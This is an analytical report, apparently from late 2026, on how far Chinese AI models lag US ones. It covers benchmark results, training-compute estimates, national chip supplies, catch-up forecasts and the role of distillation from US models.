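This kind of training explains why K3 did well even on private tests of office work, a popular type of task, and poorly in fields that Moonshot left out of its announcement. Keeping a test private does little to stop developers from raising their scores this way. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, mainly in cybersecurity and machine learning. A developer who trained on similar tasks and solved one or two more would noticeably lengthen its model's time horizon.

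Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, might copy some skills better than others. The Decoder applies this idea to K3, which the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling from Fable 5. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so training data collected from Fable 5 would contain few examples of that skill. K3 could therefore be strong at general coding but weak at cyberattacks.

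But Anthropic has no comparable reason to block advanced mathematics, and K3 was weak there too. If distillation is part of the explanation, it must also fail to pass on skills that the filters allow. This is possible because a finished proof leaves out the failed attempts that led to it, but none of these tests shows that it happened.

A shortage of computing power could limit a model during training or while it answers. A shortage while answering does not explain the First Proof result, because the K3 system spent more than 50 times as much as GPT-6 Astra and still solved nothing. K3 is also similar in size to recent GPT models, with 2.8 trillion parameters compared with close to 3 trillion for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, according to outside estimates cited by scaling01. But training compute also depends on how much data a model learns from, so models of similar size could still differ greatly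 in training compute.

Some of the gap may come from how the tests are run. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a faulty installation can lower the scores. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI checked for this with DeepSeek-V3.2, which did equally well on public benchmarks on a US host and on DeepSeek's own service. The host's connection failed often, so Epoch AI used a sample of 100 problems from the easier tiers and retried each until it finished. Technical faults affect US models too. When Epoch AI ran xAI's Grok 4 on the old Tier 4, errors occurred on eight of 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally marked those problems wrong.

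Hosting may have mattered more for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. METR estimated its time horizon at five minutes, about the same as GPT-4's, which implies a lag of 18 months. On the ECI it was at most a few months behind. It was the only one of the six models that METR expected to benefit substantially from a larger token budget, but METR could not run it reliably with one. The 18-month figure is therefore probably too high.

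Differences in prompts and hosting matter in a close comparison, but they can't plausibly explain scores of 39% against 88% on FrontierMath, or 0 of 41 against 20 of 41 on ExploitBench. AISI thinks its setup led it to underestimate open models only slightly. Training aimed at popular kinds of task, together with real weakness in sustained work and advanced mathematics, better explains the uneven results.

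### A score lowered on purpose

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how quickly a developer can remove a weakness of this kind. It is K3 with further training, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The Next Web reported in October that it scored 81% on a hacking test, up from K3's 33%. Three months of extra training had more than doubled the score, so K3's low result reflected its training more than any limit set by its size. The new score comes from a single test, and the UK and US agencies might find a smaller improvement on long attacks.

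Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, which cut the model's score from 90.5% to 81%. Anyone can now download the weaker model, but the 90.5% score is a better guide to what Moonshot can build. If other Chinese developers start to do the same, tests of their released models will overstate the US lead in cyber capabilities. Testing US models with their safeguards switched on would have the opposite effect.

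## Training compute, from DeepSeek-V3 and R1 to the models of 2026

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The largest US models have probably used at least ten times as much as the best Chinese models, but the Chinese models were only months behind in capability. DeepSeek made this contrast famous in the winter of 2024–25 with its V3 and R1 models.

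### Working out a model's compute

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a pass through the network costs about two operations per parameter. During training, the computer also works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which costs twice as much again. The total is six operations per parameter per token, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains:

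training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it is divided into many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

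6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported how long its chips ran, which gives a second way to estimate the total. The main training run took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower connections between chips. Dividing the total FLOP by this time gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. That is about 35% of the chip's theoretical maximum for 16-bit numbers, 9.89 × 10^14, and within the 30–50% range that Epoch AI gives as typical for large training runs.

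The two estimates therefore agree. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, so its efficiency was lower (17%) when measured against the chip's 8-bit speed. Anyone can check the number of active parameters by downloading the model, but outsiders have to take DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens and GPU-hours. DeepSeek could have used twice as many tokens in the same time without exceeding what the chips can do, so the agreement makes its account plausible but doesn't prove it.

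### What $5.6 million paid for

The best-known figure in the V3 report is a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, rather than taking it from its accounts. The main training run makes up $5.328 million of the total. Training the model to handle longer texts adds $238,000, and the final stage, which turns the raw model into a useful assistant, adds $10,000.

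DeepSeek wrote that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and data collection, since it covers only chip time. The $10,000 for the final stage is especially incomplete. In that stage, V3 learned to reason from the outputs of an early R1-series model, and 5,000 GPU-hours cannot have covered that model's training too.

Many people compared the $5.6 million with the roughly $100 million usually quoted for GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained in 2022. V3 used about a sixth as much compute. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on an older chip, the A100, which does about a third as much arithmetic per second as the H800. If an hour on either chip cost about the same, these two differences explain nearly all of the eighteenfold gap in cost. Any company training a model in late 2024 would have benefited from the faster chips, so only the reduction in compute reflects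 better methods.

### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. The main finding of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) was that a good base model can learn to reason by trial and error, without examples of reasoning written by people. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, on questions whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks.

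For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program gave each one a reward for being correct and for following the required format. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO uses less memory and compute than PPO, the older method, because PPO needs a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward.

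R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches, but they were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test.

DeepSeek added the cost of this work to the revised paper, which also appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. R1-Zero, R1 and the preparation of training data took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per hour. This figure excludes the base model, V3, though news reports sometimes gave it as the cost of building R1. V3 and R1 together took about 2.9 million GPU-hours, or $5.9 million, of which the reasoning work was only 5%.

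R1 improved much less at software engineering. DeepSeek said it had done little trial-and-error training on such tasks because each attempt takes a long time to check. Later Chinese models showed a similar pattern, with better results on short tasks than on long ones.

### Four months or five weeks behind

R1's lag behind OpenAI depends on which model one thinks it matched. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but only 34 days after developers got access to the full o1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), R1 scored higher than o1-preview's generation of models but three points lower than o1.

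The longer lag better reflects what the two companies could build. OpenAI published test results for the full o1 in September 2024, on the day it released o1-preview. It announced o1's successor, o3, on 20 December, a month before R1 came out, though customers couldn't use it until April. DeepSeek had therefore come close to a model that OpenAI had been working with for at least four months.

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion in market value, because investors feared that cheap models would reduce demand for its chips. Demand grew instead, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

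Nvidia sold the H800 to China legally until the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 of them, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048. R1 therefore showed that the original rules had a large loophole. It provided little evidence about the stricter rules that followed, though some took it as proof that US export controls had failed.

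The claim that China had caught up did not last either. By November 2025, the lag on the ECI was back to almost seven months, or about five in Epoch AI's later data. The claim that held up best was that adding reasoning to a strong base model took little compute. DeepSeek had published its method, and within ten months Alibaba and Moonshot had released reasoning models that scored well above R1.

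### Estimates for other models

Few companies publish as much as DeepSeek. For the rest, Epoch AI works from reports about chips and training time, or from whatever else it can find, and labels each estimate with its confidence. About 90% of the time, the true value should be within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one.

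The next table shows Epoch AI's training compute estimates for seven models, in units of 10^24 FLOP, with the ranges that the labels imply. The ECI scores are from Epoch AI's late 2025 data, and the V3 score is for the March 2025 update.

| Model | Released | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Label | Implied range | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | likely | 2–210 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 | confident | 1–10 | 136.5 |
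| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 350 | likely | 35–3,500 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | speculative | 16–16,000 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | speculative | 2–2,000 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 15 | speculative | 0.5–470 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | likely | 0.4–42 | 145.1 |

V3 scored almost 11 points higher than GPT-4 with about a sixth of the compute. The comparison with Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is more striking because the two models are almost the same age. Grok 3 used about a hundred times as much compute as V3 but scored only 2.2 points higher, less than two months of progress at the frontier. Even if the estimate of Grok 3's compute is ten times too high, Grok 3 still used about ten times as much as V3.

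But differences between US companies are also large. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with an estimated eighth of the training compute. Both compute estimates are labeled "speculative", so the true ratio could be very different, but these figures don't support ranking companies, let alone countries, by compute alone.

Compute predicts performance better within one family of models than across companies. If a developer trains a larger version of a model with the same methods and similar data, scaling laws (formulas fitted to earlier training runs) predict fairly well how much its scores will improve. When methods and data differ, as they do between companies, Epoch AI finds that performance is less predictable but still correlated with compute.

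When Epoch AI has little information about how a company trained a model, it sometimes estimates the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. It warns against using those estimates to study how compute affects scores, because the relationship is already built into them.

### The models of 2026

The formula also works for recent Chinese models, whose developers publish model sizes and sometimes the number of training tokens. In the next table, the figures for DeepSeek V4 come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and those for Kimi K2 from *Kimi K2* (2025). *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives K3's size. The range for K3 assumes that Moonshot used at least as many tokens as for K2 and no more than DeepSeek used for V4 Pro.

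| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 15.5–33 trillion (assumed) | 10–21 |

V4 Pro thus used about three times as much compute as V3, which was released 16 months earlier. K3 probably used three to seven times as much as K2. Neither V4 Pro nor K3 used more compute than GPT-4, which was more than three years old when K3 came out.

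The leading US developers don't publish active parameter counts or training token counts for their flagships, and Epoch AI's table lists the training compute of most Claude and Gemini models of 2025 as unknown. Observers have guessed from API prices that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 650 billion active parameters and Mythos 5 about 1.3 trillion. If Anthropic trained them on as many tokens as V4 Pro, they used about 130 and 260 × 10^24 FLOP, or 13 and 27 times as much as V4 Pro. Both the sizes and the token count are guesses, but totals this large would not be unusual. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 100 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI's trend implies about 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027.

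These figures understate the total training compute for reasoning models because the formula covers only the main training run. Trial-and-error training added about 5% to R1's GPU-hours, but developers have since expanded it. Open developers made rapid progress with this kind of training and with longer reasoning, while most of their models stayed at around one trillion total parameters. K3, with 2.8 trillion, was an attempt to catch up in size as well.

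### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

A tenfold difference in compute sounds like more than a few months. But the frontier's compute has been growing several times over each year, so not long ago US developers were themselves working with a tenth of what they have now. A simple model turns the ratio into a lag:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute × yearly gain in efficiency)

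OpenAI's total computing power has grown about fourfold a year. If the compute for its largest training runs grows at the same rate and training methods don't improve, a developer with a tenth of the compute is 20 months behind.

Better methods shorten the lag, because a Chinese developer can use today's methods to match an older US model that was trained with earlier ones. Tom's Hardware reported Moonshot's claim that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold each year, the lag falls from 20 months to 12.

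K3's lag on the ECI was only four to five months, which in this model corresponds to a compute ratio of about 2.5. The actual ratio between K3 and the US models it matched may have been smaller than ten. For example, GPT-5 used only three to seven times as much compute as K3 if Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 is right. Otherwise, something other than compute made up the difference, or the index overstates K3's capability.

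DeepSeek has reported large gains in training efficiency. V4 Flash took a quarter less compute to train than V3, yet its base model beat that of V3.2, V3's successor, on most of DeepSeek's internal tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports that the new model's base version performed as well as V4 Pro's with at most 16 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion. Training it on the same number of tokens would therefore take a third of the compute or less. DeepSeek attributes part of the improvement to better selection of training data. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and they do not cover the long tasks on which Chinese models are weakest.

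Such methods spread quickly because many developers publish them. DeepSeek described GRPO and its version of mixture-of-experts in enough detail for others to use them. US companies also benefit from these publications, and they don't have to publish their own methods in return. The Chinese developers gain more from this exchange only if US methods also become known, through papers, employees who change jobs, or new products that show something is possible. For example, DeepSeek developed R1 after the release of o1 had shown that long reasoning worked, although OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1.

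### Imitation and the compute it hides

Distillation can also replace compute. DeepSeek demonstrated this by training several small models on R1's answers, after which they reasoned much better. The formula includes only the compute used to train the student, so a distilled model looks more efficient than it would if the formula also included a share of the teacher's training compute.

It is harder to tell how much V3 learned from OpenAI's models. In the revised R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It denied deliberately adding such answers in the last phase of the main training run, when developers often use their best data. Any company that collected text from the web in 2024 would have picked up some of the same pages.

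Imitating other models can't fully explain the abilities of DeepSeek's models, since V3's base model learned mainly from ordinary web pages and books, and R1-Zero learned to reason from rewards for correct answers. Chinese companies have since been accused of distillation that involved collecting other models' outputs more deliberately and on a much larger scale. If those accusations are right, the teacher models' compute contributed more to the models of 2026 than to R1.

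### Where the rest of the compute goes

A company's final training run uses only part of its compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares what OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on research compute with the cost of training the models they released about three months later. Most of the money went to experiments and unreleased models.

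US companies can therefore have a large advantage in compute that the size of their models doesn't show. They can try more ideas, but a follower who waits to see which ones work avoids spending compute on the failures. Waiting helps a follower stay close, but it is less useful to a developer trying to take the lead, who would have to spend compute on failed ideas too.

Serving customers takes up another large part of the compute. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so they probably have fewer paying customers to serve and more of their chips free for training. But K3 attracted so many users that Moonshot ran short of compute and had to stop accepting new subscribers.

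### How much compute each country has

Estimates of national totals count chips and convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. In early 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It added up four sources:

| Source | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
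|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

A second ChinaTalk author independently estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and reached nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging, but both authors had to guess a great deal, and ChinaTalk does not expect the figure to be accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

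The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so China's share was about 14%. Epoch AI (October 2026) gives a lower figure. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI counts chips by location, so it leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Without those chips, ChinaTalk's total for China falls to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world's compute, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

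The estimates of smuggling differ more. Epoch AI's median estimate through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records give some idea of the scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available data on large Chinese computing sites as a lower bound because they cover only systems that researchers could verify.

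Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of a chip's usefulness. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the October 2023 export rules, has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but ChinaTalk thinks its fast memory may make it better than the H100 at running trained models. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so developers get less out of these chips than the specifications suggest and prefer Western ones for training when they can get them.

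The largest US AI data centres are far bigger than the largest Chinese ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Horinger is still big enough to train a very large model. On paper, it could repeat V3's main training run in a day and a half. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved on H800s, it could complete a run of 100 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the size of V4 Pro's, in six weeks, while Colossus 2 would need three days. Huawei's chips would take longer in practice, and the run would occupy the whole site. But these estimates suggest that China's shortage limits how many large experiments its companies can run, and how many customers they can serve at once, more than it limits the size of any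 one model.

### Will the shortage widen the gap?

Chip production is the main reason to think it will. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. In computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory supply should improve from then on, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

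The Council on Foreign Relations also expects China's shortage to worsen, because demand for compute is growing faster than Huawei can expand production. It claims that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figures suggest this is too pessimistic, since they imply that a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. If Nvidia's production then tripled, Huawei would still need only about a fortyfold increase to reach half of it. Huawei is unlikely to achieve either increase, so the council's broader point still holds.

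Imports could increase China's computing power much sooner than domestic production. The council calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Restrictions reduce China's access to compute, and the US rule of November 2026 on remote access affects what ChinaTalk estimated to be China's largest source.

Those who doubt that the gap will widen point to K3, which analysts at Bank of America took as evidence that Chinese developers can still make large advances despite limited compute. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* adds that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train new ones. Meituan says it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. In August 2026, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examined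 whether this claim was plausible. On paper, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, although Epoch AI attributes this to a pause in Nvidia's exports.

Chinese developers are also reducing the computing and memory their models need to run. With a million-token text, V4 Pro uses 27% as much computing per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory to keep track of the text. Such savings leave more chips for research, though US companies have the same incentive to find them.

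The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a growing shortage of chips would increase the lag only slowly. In the simple model above, if the compute ratio rose from 10 to 25, about the present ratio between Nvidia's output and Huawei's, the lag would grow from 12 months to 17. K3 shows that Chinese developers have so far done better than such a calculation predicts, but it doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. V4 Pro was trained with much less compute than the US flagships, and DeepSeek itself estimated that the model was three to six months behind them in reasoning.

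## How long Chinese developers would need to catch up

Kimi K3 came out four to five months after US models of similar strength, but Chinese developers may need more or less time than that to reach today's US frontier. How long they need depends on how good the best US models are, including those that outsiders can't test, and on whether Chinese developers can keep up their pace. By late 2026, the US government and US companies were trying to slow them down.

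### Models that outsiders cannot test

Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, three and a half months after the first known internal use of Mythos Preview. Scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview.

To compare what developers can build rather than what they sell, one has to correct for the delays on both sides:

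lag between developers = lag between releases + US delay before release − Chinese delay before release

By public release dates, K3 was 4.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. The lag would be 5.3 months if we assume that OpenAI used its model internally for six weeks before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and that Moonshot released K3 two weeks after finishing it.

On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K2.6 narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.6, a model about two months older. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* makes a larger correction, raising the lag from under two months to about six, mainly because Anthropic already had Mythos Preview in February. But K2.6 didn't match Mythos Preview, so that model's date can't show when US developers reached K2.6's level. Mythos Preview instead shows how much further Chinese developers had to go.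 K2.6 was about 10 points behind it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 7.6 points behind the best released US model.

In July, scaling01 suggested that US companies were keeping back their best models because it was legally unclear whether they could release models with dangerous cyber or weapons-related abilities. Scaling01 expected GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 to end talk of China catching up once they were released. The results for GPT-6 have been mixed. Franzen reported that when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. But GPT-6 Astra did far better on First Proof's research problems than the system built on K3.

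OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September over safety concerns. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and this cancellation have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

The known unreleased Chinese models are mostly unfinished. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but was still training it late that month. One exception is Moonshot's version of K3.1 Pro with stronger hacking skills.

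Chinese companies also have a reason to release models quickly. Lambert explained in Interconnects that they originally published their weights to gain users, attention and feedback, which an unreleased model can't bring. The lag is therefore probably longer when internal models are included than when only public ones are, by about a month for an ordinary release and by more when a US company holds a model back for longer.

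### The forecast for Mythos Preview

In July 2026, scaling01 forecast when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which has an estimated ECI score of 161. The trend line through past Chinese records reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced the model. The 90% range runs from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027, or 8.7 to 14.4 months after the announcement.

A simple formula gives nearly the same answer:

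months to catch up = points still to gain ÷ points gained per month

On 7 April, Moonshot's best model was Kimi K2.5, with 148.2 points, so Moonshot needed another 12.8 points to catch up. Scaling01 estimates that Moonshot gains 13.8 points a year, or 1.15 a month, so catching up would take about eleven months. The backward-looking gap was shorter, since GPT-5 had passed K2.5's level eight months before.

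Scaling01 also forecast that Moonshot would reach 161 on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai on 31 December. These dates conflict with the March forecast, because China as a whole can't reach a score later than one of its companies does. The national trend line lags because it also reflects older and weaker models, and K3 was already above it. Late December is therefore a better central estimate from the same data.

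The published range is also too narrow. It is based on a score of exactly 161 for Mythos Preview, although the estimate has an interval from 158 to 166. At Moonshot's pace, a target of 158 would make the catch-up date two and a half months earlier, and a target of 166 would make it more than four months later. The range also includes only the uncertainty in the trend line, although individual models can score well above or below that line.

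Epoch AI's later data hardly change the forecast. K3's score has risen by 1.8 points since scaling01 calculated it, but Fable 5's has risen by 2.5 points, to 162.5. If Mythos Preview's score rose as much as Fable 5's, Moonshot would need about two and a half weeks longer.

It is unclear whether K3.1 Pro has already matched Mythos Preview. The data described earlier include no ECI score for K3.1 Pro, and other indices give conflicting results. Raschka's figure of 93 days on 3 December implies that the first closed model to equal K3.1 Pro came out on 1 September, so K3.1 Pro should be ahead of Fable 5 on the index he used. On the current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro has 46 points, one fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a point behind Fable 5 on an older version of the index. That would put K3.1 Pro slightly below Mythos Preview.

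If K3.1 Pro did match Mythos Preview in October, the lag depends on the starting date:

| Start of the count | Lag of K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Release of Fable 5, 9 June | 4.5 months |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview, 7 April | 6.5 months |
| First known internal use, 24 February | 7.9 months |

Any of these would be shorter than the forecast eleven months. There is less evidence that Chinese models are ahead of schedule in cyber. Barry estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which CAISI assessed in September, lags closed models by six to seven months. That would put it level with closed models from roughly February or March, before Mythos Preview was announced.

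If K3.1 Pro fell short, the next large Chinese models may not come soon. The Business Times reports that GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K4 may not arrive until mid-2027. The first quarter of 2027 is close to scaling01's central forecast, and mid-2027 is at the end of the forecast range.

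A model that matched Mythos Preview in March would still be well behind the US frontier. On Epoch AI's trend, the leading US model should score about 169 by now, though that estimate may be too high. Starting from K3's score in July and gaining 13.8 points a year, Moonshot would reach 169 in May 2027, five and a half months from now. If its pace halved from December, it would need about eleven months.

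### Home-grown and borrowed progress

All these dates assume that past trends continue. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argued that the current gap matters less than the gap that would exist if US companies slowed down. They wrote after Dario Amodei had called for pacing, and they considered a US slowdown without an agreement with China.

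Tilmanr and Schaeffer divide the capabilities of Chinese models into two parts. The home-grown part comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The rest comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers, purchased training environments (tasks on which a model practises) and the use of US models in research.

A US slowdown could therefore affect the same five-month lag in different ways. If Chinese progress is entirely home-grown, each month that the US frontier stands still reduces the lag by a month. If Chinese developers mainly copy the frontier, they will run out of things to copy as they approach it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) similarly argues that copying methods and learning from stronger models mainly helps companies with little compute catch up, and that they would need to develop better methods of their own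 to take the lead.

A US slowdown wouldn't remove all the borrowed capability. Smuggled chips would keep working, and Chinese developers could continue to distill existing US models unless US companies stopped them. The effect on the gap depends as much on enforcement as on the slowdown itself. Tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to reduce.

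### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers on a large scale. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US think tank SCSP, compiles the figures in the table from Anthropic's reports of February and June 2026. Each figure is a minimum.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills the company was after, according to Anthropic |
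|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe replies |

Alibaba's alleged exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June, averaging about 640,000 a day. SCSP reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts, and Anthropic competes with all four companies. The counts also exclude any use of other US models.

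The volume of text matters more than the number of exchanges. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That is at most 3% of the 15.5 trillion tokens in Kimi K2's main training run, but developers use such data mostly in later training, which needs far less text. Lambert's team trained its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion tokens of worked examples at that stage, so he thinks several hundred billion could noticeably improve a model.

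Even a small amount of another model's output can teach a model to reason. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. By Lambert's assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 4 billion tokens, though some were for grading answers, which probably produced less text. Lambert still expected the exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

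Epoch AI also estimated in April how much compute distillation might save. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's answers, the saving was "multiple orders of magnitude" (roughly a factor of hundreds) on a set of mathematics problems, but only severalfold on the science test GPQA. Small distilled models also lost much of R1's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 7 billion scored 49.1%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed across a broad range of skills by a factor of several, but less than ten.

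In the simple compute model described earlier, a developer with a tenth of the compute is twelve months behind. A threefold saving from distillation would reduce that to about six months, close to the lag on the ECI. Distillation could therefore explain the shorter lag, but published research and the knowledge that an idea works also help a follower save compute, so the six-month reduction is a high estimate of distillation's contribution.

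Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor, or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months. He points out in Interconnects that training a model on another model's answers can unexpectedly make it worse, so using them well takes research. More importantly, the best models now learn through a lot of trial and error, which requires them to produce their own answers. After K3 came out, he wrote there that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree".

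*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, supports this view. Developers use distilled data mainly to give a model a starting point, and the large improvements come afterwards, from trial and error. The researcher suspects that Chinese companies prefer distillation because paying people to write examples is slower and more expensive. If so, blocking distillation would raise their costs without depriving them of the skill.

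This argument is weaker if a US model also helps during the trial-and-error stage. A student model can write its own answers while a stronger model grades them, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way. Lambert thought it very unlikely that DeepSeek had connected Claude directly to a training run, because the requests came from so many scattered accounts. But a company could also use a batch of Claude's grades to train its own grading model.

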